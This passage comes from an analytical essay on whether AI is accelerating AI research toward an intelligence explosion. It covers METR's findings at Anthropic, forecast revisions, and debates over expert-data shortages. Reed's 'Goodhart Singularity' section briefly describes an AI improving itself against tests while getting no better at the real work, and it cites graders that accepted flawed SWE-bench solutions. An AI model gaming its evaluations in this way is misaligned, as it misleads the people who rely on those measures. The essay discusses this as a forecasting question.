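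The essay also reports a survey in which 130 research staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the sample size and framing and noting that people are bad at answering such questions.

Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones.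 The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring criteria. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. The choice of moments favours the models, since the researcher had made a mistake in every one. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

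Anthropic concludes that people's remaining advantage is "research taste", or knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. On this account, AI already does most of the work in some kinds of research but still needs human workers to set the direction.

### Twice as fast

In the second half of 2026, METR investigated whether all this made Anthropic's models improve faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main measure was a score combining many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

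Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's statement that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. That statement deserves some weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic and had not expected the result.

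Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it. The company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already met it.

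This is the most direct evidence so far on the threshold for acceleration, but a higher speed doesn't show that each step will come faster than the last, because automation would speed up research even if *r* were well below 1. As AI takes over more of the work, total research labour grows and progress speeds up. Once AI does nearly all of the work, that source of growth is used up, and only then does further acceleration depend on *r*. At this stage, a fast takeoff and a temporary boost would both look like a doubling of speed during 2026.

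Davidson draws much the same distinction. He now expects full automation much sooner, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion, which he says "could go either way". Even without one, he expects AI to progress two to three times as fast once research is automated.

### Better algorithms and falling loss

Whether software can improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips also depends on how much past progress came from software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

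This makes a software intelligence explosion more plausible, since AI researchers could speed up the larger part of progress without new chips. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A model can take little computing power to train because its developer first ran many experiments to find an efficient method. His account therefore weakens the idea that progress comes mainly from bigger training runs, but it does not answer the objection about experiments.

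Algorithmic gains multiply, so three improvements that each get 1.3 times as much out of the same computing power together get 2.2 times as much. Developers call such improvements compute multipliers, and Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude will eventually find them "entirely by itself".

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models gave to the right continuation rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent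 a year in the second.

The bend is striking, and the newer training methods can't directly explain it, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. It also concerns the threshold on acceleration. But a curve of results can't show what caused them. The improvement might come from AI systems doing research, from people's better ideas, or from more spending on pretraining.

### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

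The group behind AI 2027, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times and changed its milestones along the way. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is now reached roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI, which is close to what Cotra means by parity.

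| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence in April 2028, if superhuman coders exist by March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner; even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

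AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April 2026 change. In August the forecasters also changed their method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, based on how long the extra speed takes to double. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, so programmers work at five times their normal speed.

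The November revision came five days after METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The 1.7 figure fits METR's estimates, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

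They used several methods, and the results mostly agreed. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks put it in late 2027. Staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027. Most of these methods use data from a single company over a single year, which makes their agreement less reassuring. If the speed-up were 1.4, as in METR's comparison across developers, and AI caused the same share of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

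The group's record so far is mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, which still makes the scenario too fast by that measure. In August, however, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they inferred three months later, so the model was too slow if that inference is the standard. To their credit, they published both misses. But forecasts that move from 2029 to 2027 within a year can't be much more precise than the evidence of the past few months, and the November forecast may move again.

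### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI will transform AI research but expects no fast takeoff. In his essay on "lossy self-improvement" at Interconnects, he predicts that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because the losses in self-improvement grow as companies add more computing power and agents.

Lambert first argues that the work agents can automate is narrow. They are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He writes that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. As a doctoral student, he heard similar promises about AutoML, a field that was supposed to design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

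Each additional agent also helps less than the last. A researcher can direct three or four agents well, and a few researchers can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. If each agent independently has a 20 percent chance of finding an improvement, ten agents have an 89 percent chance of finding it, and another thousand can add only 11 points. Adding copies doesn't help at all with an idea that the model would never produce.

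Lambert also doubts that executives will give AI agents control of billions of dollars' worth of chips for research with no people involved. The experiments that companies let agents run cost less than a million dollars a day.

METR's results on judgement fit his first point closely. His second looks weaker now that thousands of OpenAI's agents have together solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a checker can verify their results, and no such checker exists for a research programme. METR's twofold speed-up does not yet refute his prediction of a straight line, because a line can become steeper once and then stay straight. The speed would have to keep rising to refute him.

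Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, an effect he called the "complexity brake." This is true to some extent, and every estimate of *r* already accounts for it. The brake prevents acceleration only if it is strong enough to bring *r* below 1, and neither man estimates its strength.

Lambert and Anthropic disagree mainly about where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that great ideas come years apart and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each person would direct far more work. Lambert thinks this kind of progress makes the industry extremely good at improving what it already has, but that a takeoff would need new kinds of AI, such as systems that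 keep learning after training. Anthropic concedes that judgement might not improve with more computing and data, and that the trend could then stall, though it thinks this unlikely.

If Lambert is right, the expertise of the few people who design AI is the hardest for AI to replace. It is also among the hardest to collect, because good researchers seldom write down their sense of which experiment to run next, and the experiment that would confirm their judgment may take months.

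## The dispute over whether a shortage of expert data would slow takeoff

Most forecasts of automated research assume that AI will solve the shortage of expert data. In these forecasts, an automated researcher finds a way to learn from far fewer examples, and developers could then buy fewer. Critics doubt this would work, because AI may need the experts' data before it can do that research. If they are right, takeoff would come later and might also be slower.

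### Patel's dilemma

AI developers were paying for practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as a new employee does. If they won't, he argued, human-level AI is not near, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use before they start work.

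Patel's best example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this answer missed what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so an AI would need a separate training run for each laboratory and another for each new small task, while a human assistant learns these things from a few words of correction.

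Patel considered the reply that developers are teaching these skills clumsily in order to build an automated AI researcher, whose millions of copies will then work out how to learn efficiently. He found this "super implausible", because a system that lacks a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a model doesn't need to make slides as well as a consultant to automate AI research. Developers were teaching such skills anyway, which suggested to him that they expected to keep adding skills one at a time.

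The developers' spending is weaker evidence than Patel thought. If a company spends $10 million teaching its model to build spreadsheets and earns an extra $1 million a month as a result, it gets its money back in ten months. The project therefore makes sense even if the company expects models that learn on the job within two years.

The other half of the dilemma has also held up badly, and Patel himself has changed his mind. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Results in mathematics persuaded him, because AI systems had solved a Millennium Prize problem even though there was little sign that they could ask deep questions or open up new fields. He argues that these abilities matter even less in AI research, where a developer mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient,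 and an experiment can answer that. A model could then automate much of AI research while still learning far less efficiently than a person. Patel had dismissed this possibility eleven months earlier, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it more plausible. But nobody has yet seen an automated researcher discover a learning method as efficient as a child's.

### Expert systems again

Patel's dilemma drew on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which builds open AI models. Millidge compared the trade in expert data to the era of expert systems, though specialists now supply examples of their reasoning for a model to imitate, where they once supplied rules. He took the need for so many examples as a sign that the models lack the core learning ability that human-level AI must have. He thought that covering every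 human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and that the approach was unlikely to "suddenly bootstrap to superintelligence."

Millidge also thought that forecasters were crediting algorithms for progress that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2, an older model from Meta, but performs vastly better. He attributed most of the difference to training data that closely matches the tests. To check this, he proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same amount of computing.

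Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, later ran a similar experiment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how they trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge's view on data, at least for small models. Large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, so careful selection may help them less.

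The experiment provides much less evidence about experts, because it covered only pretraining and left out the examples that developers buy from professionals. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says the improvements came mostly from better ways of filtering text and producing synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this work too, by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results.

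The comparison with expert systems is also imperfect, because a rule in an expert system applied only to the cases it fitted, while a model that learns from worked examples can apply some of the skill to tasks that nobody wrote examples for. Even if little of the skill carried over, a developer could keep looking for valuable skills that its model lacked and building practice environments for them. At 100,000 expert hours per occupation, the figure in the earlier example, covering the whole economy would cost less than developers spend on computing in a year. AI could also do more and more of this building. This approach could automate a great many jobs within a decade or so without any model learning as a person does, though progress would look more like steady expansion than an explosion.

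Millidge has since become more optimistic about how far such training carries over. In September 2026, Patel asked him what might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge suggested a lasting gap between practice environments and real work, but called this "unlikely" because models already generalise from reinforcement learning to some extent (transcript in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

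### The ceiling on human data

The most detailed reply to the sceptics came in the same month from Forethought, in its essay on data bottlenecks. It separates three kinds of shortage:

| Shortage of | What the developer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of what it already has | More programming tasks of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's worked solution instead of a student's |
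| Coverage | Skills that are missing from its data | The steps in building a spreadsheet, when it has only finished ones |

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back a software intelligence explosion, because better software achieves the same ability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Forethought takes the other two shortages more seriously. It also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, since examples of good code are plentiful but examples of good research taste are few. The claim in its title therefore applies only once AI can already do most of the research.

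The argument about quality concerns the "human-quality ceiling", Forethought's term for roughly the best data that a developer can easily get from experts or their work. Below the ceiling, a developer can improve its data by throwing out bad text, hiring better experts or having a model rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. Above it, there is nobody left to copy, so an AI system would have to think about a problem for a long time, record the result, and train its successor to reach the same result quickly.

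AlphaGo Zero's search did this for Go, but it could use the rules of the game to correct its mistakes. Forethought expects AI research to have enough checks too, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build environments around tasks that they can check but could not do themselves, so some training data already goes beyond the experts' own abilities. Forethought still thinks that data will be harder to improve beyond expert level, because AI will have to create the kind of data that developers can now simply collect.

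The shortage of coverage appears when AI starts to invent things. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new design. A model that had matched human researchers on the old design might then fall behind them on the new one. A single paper about the invention would not help much, since a model that learns slowly needs examples of an idea in many different settings.

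Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". AI systems could make up for it by writing the missing tutorials and practice problems themselves, although they often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. People face a version of it too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a new technique. The disadvantage disappears once AI can master an idea from a few documents.

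### When the handicap grows

Forethought's central claim is that a shortage of expert data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, AI without the shortage would take four months to go from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. The shortage stretches these periods to six months and one and a half months. Each takes 50 percent longer, but the second is still only a quarter as long as the first.

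The arithmetic is correct if the handicap is the same at every step. As in the forecasts of automated research, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times when *r* is 1.2. Making every doubling take half as long again leaves this ratio unchanged. But if the handicap itself is multiplied by *h* from each step to the next, the ratio becomes:

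*h* × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1.2, the ratio reaches 1 when *h* is about 1.12. A handicap that grows by 12 percent a step is therefore enough to stop the acceleration:

| Handicap, with *r* at 1.2 | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| None | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 |
| 50 percent longer at every step | 9, 8.0, 7.1, 6.4, 5.7 |
| 50 percent longer at first, then growing by 12 percent a step | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
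| 50 percent longer at first, then growing by 20 percent a step | 9, 9.6, 10.3, 11.0, 11.8 |

At 12 percent a step, which is not an extreme assumption, the handicap doubles in six steps, while the software becomes 64 times as efficient. If *r* were 2, the handicap would have to grow by about 41 percent a step to have the same effect.

There are reasons to expect the handicap from missing expert data to grow somewhat. A technique that AI invents after five rounds of progress may depend on four earlier ones that people never wrote about either, so each round takes the system further from anything in the human record. Human experts, who can still help early in the explosion, would also gradually become useless. On the other hand, every improvement in sample efficiency shrinks the handicap. Forethought also says its argument would be stronger if data has been getting steadily harder to improve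 as it nears the ceiling. That difficulty would already have slowed past progress, so progress above the ceiling would accelerate more than the old trend suggests.

Forethought prefers the version with a single slowdown, but it has no measurements showing that the handicap stays constant. A commenter on the essay raised the related doubt that an explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and a slow learner's taste would soon be out of date.

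The ceiling could also lower *r*. In Patel and Han's experiment, the twelvefold gain from data is 3.6 doublings and the gain from model design is 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total. Suppose an *r* of 1.2 splits the same way, with 0.8 coming from data and 0.4 from everything else. If each doubling of research effort above the ceiling brings only half as many doublings through better data, *r* falls to 0.8, and each step takes longer than the last. The split at the leading companies could be quite different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of software progress after pretraining, where most expert data goes, among the big open questions.

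One good piece of evidence for Forethought's view is that developers have been close to the ceiling in many subjects for some time, and AI progress has not visibly slowed. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a sensible guess about the average delay, but whether the explosion accelerates depends on how the delay changes from step to step.

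### Learning methods that transfer

Efficient learning matters so much to this argument because current models train on far more text than a person ever takes in. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words and word fragments by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times the person's total.

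Larger models learn from less data, but Patel argues that size alone can't make them as data-efficient as humans. The standard formula for prediction error has separate terms for size and data, which are about equal in a well-balanced model. In an infinitely large model, the size term would be zero, so the data term could nearly double without making the model any worse. The model would still need about a tenth of the data. Human-level efficiency therefore probably requires a different way of learning.

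Forethought expects AI researchers to find a way around a shortage of expert data. They could improve training from scratch, let a model learn from whatever it is currently reading, generate more practice from each real example, or replace the current kind of network. Forethought is unsure about the first option because nobody knows how much more sample-efficient training from scratch has become.

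The researchers would develop the training method on digital tasks inside a data centre, and it might then fail in hospitals and factories. Forethought replies that a training method can carry over to new domains even when a network trained with it can't. A network that has learned only chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works well for images, sound and robots. Similarly, human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory.

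AI researchers could also test for transfer directly. They might develop a method on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns an online game, a specialised accounting program or an awkward government computer system. A method that works across such different tasks would probably work in an office too. Human brains can do modern jobs even though they evolved without any such test.

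The distinction is good, but the examples are all successes that Forethought picked with hindsight. Self-play worked superbly in two-player games and then disappointed in Diplomacy. AlphaZero's method also moved between games whose exact result is known at the end. Even a learning method that transfers well needs a way to measure how well it has done each new task, and it can't carry that measure over from chess.

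### Tasks that leave no record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this lack of feedback would keep an isolated data centre from producing general superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed 2026) is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. An AI system that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests but might not detect that it was getting no better at the work. As evidence, Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, that the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions the automatic grader accepted.

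His main argument is that most tasks leave no record to learn from. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, while for other jobs the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows step by step how founders persuaded investors to fund their companies. He compares training on descriptions of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue, makes the same point about tacit and undocumented knowledge.

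Reed doubts that simulation can make up for the missing data, because some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody, perhaps including the customers themselves, knows whether customers will like a new restaurant until it opens. His own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each session, but the other players make his plans worthless within minutes.

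Reed told Transformer that missing data would slow AI research as well. The work includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and making chips, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin training. He also suspects that the first attempt would fail and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

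The figure of several years is a guess, not based on any calculation. Reed's case is strong against the idea that a system could already be expert in everything when it leaves the data centre. It is weaker against faster progress in AI software, because laboratories work on the real task every day. Reed accepts this for coding, which he treats as an exception. Data about a job also starts to accumulate once somebody does it, so a system that learned as quickly as a good trainee could start learning on its first day at work. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to try it on, so the two sides disagree about whether digital problems are varied enough for that.

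### What self-driving cars had to wait for

Self-driving cars are a useful test of how AI learns outside a simulator. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, contrast them with AlphaZero. According to Transformer, they argue that both improve through repeated practice, but the cars have taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits restrict the speed of each round of learning. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for the delay: developers have to wait for failures to occur in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system learns.

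Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The company calculated that they had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The method eventually worked, but after sixteen years it covered only a handful of cities.

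Some of that time went into learning to drive, and a better learner would have needed less of it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of watching things move.

Companies spent the rest of the time proving that the cars were safe, which better sample efficiency doesn't speed up. American drivers cause roughly one death every 100 million miles. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, there would be a 37 percent chance of no deaths in their first 100 million miles and a 5 percent chance of none in their first 300 million. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that its cars are safer than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need five and a half years to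 drive that far, whereas AlphaZero, at its training speed, could have played 300 million games of chess in under three days. Ten thousand cars would need only about 200 days, but few cities would accept that many before they were shown to be safe.

A major change to the software may also make miles driven on earlier versions less informative. An AI system that rewrote itself every week could never drive 300 million miles on a single version, unless regulators accepted simulations or evidence from earlier versions.

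How far this applies to other work depends on how much harm a mistake does. A company can let an AI system draft a thousand invoices on Monday, have a clerk check them, and use a better version on Tuesday. Mistakes in surgery or in running a power station can kill people, as they can in driving. Takeoff could therefore be quick in office work, including most AI research, but slow where errors can be fatal.

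### Recording the workplace

If experts' knowledge isn't written down, developers could try recording people at work. Forethought estimates that having 1,000 people in a job record their screens and wear cameras for four months would give AI about 300 years of experience of that job. Covering all 923 occupations in the US government's catalogue would take 923,000 people, less than 1% of American workers. But Transformer thinks such recordings are probably too unstructured for today's training methods, so the plan depends on already having an AI that can learn from relatively little data.

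Those 300 years would also consist of four-month pieces. They would include thousands of completed tax returns, but not the full development of a drug or a bridge's first ten years of use. A bank's recordings would show loan officers approving mortgages, but not which borrowers later defaulted. Old files can supply some of these outcomes. Recording more people wouldn't supply the rest, because the only way to learn how a ten-year project turns out is to wait or to find someone who has already done one.

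Forethought worries more that companies will refuse to share their data. A firm's records of how it works often keep it ahead of its rivals, and an AI developer that trained on them could sell the same skill to everyone. Companies that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. Forethought thinks that an AI developer could offer a firm more money than it would ever earn on its own, or could train a private model that only that firm may use. Private models would learn more slowly, because each would be trained on only one company's records.

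Even generous offers to buy companies' data might fail. Forethought imagines three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's yearly profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two that sold share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they had before, so no pair wants to sell without the third. An agreement to sell together and split the $9 equally would give each company $3, but any one of them could get $4 by breaking it.

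Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, but it expects competition to wear down resistance, since a firm that refuses AI will struggle once a rival adopts it. It guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That seems too confident, because hospitals, courts and government offices hold a great deal of expert knowledge, and many of them face little competition. Reed, by contrast, concludes that the owners of such data have far more bargaining power than they realise.

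### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that could inform both sides. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in "'It's Soon'". Einstein completed the theory in 1915. Patel suggests a harder version, in which the model's knowledge ends in 1700 and the researchers measure how quickly it arrives at general relativity.

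A cutoff of 1911 is a good choice because most of the ingredients already existed. Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, so the model could test a new theory of gravity against a figure already in its data. A model with data only up to 1700 would also have to invent the geometry.

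The examiners could also test the model on how far the sun bends passing starlight, another number it had never seen. In 1911 Einstein calculated a little under one arcsecond. His finished theory gives about twice that, and astronomers confirmed the larger figure in 1919. A model that merely repeated the best physics in its training data would get the wrong answer.

Failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. A model might fail because it learns slowly from so little text, even if it could have made the discovery with more. Success could also mislead, since modern editions of old books have introductions that mention later physics, and researchers who know the answer might unintentionally steer the model towards it.

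A model that passed would have discovered a theory that no expert of the time could have taught it. It would still have to learn to use the theory without textbooks, and Forethought expects AI to struggle with this. In December 1915, about a month after Einstein presented his equations, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild used them to work out the exact gravitational field around a star, with little more than Einstein's papers to learn from. A model that found the equations but needed a million worked examples before it could solve such a problem would still face the paradigm tax.
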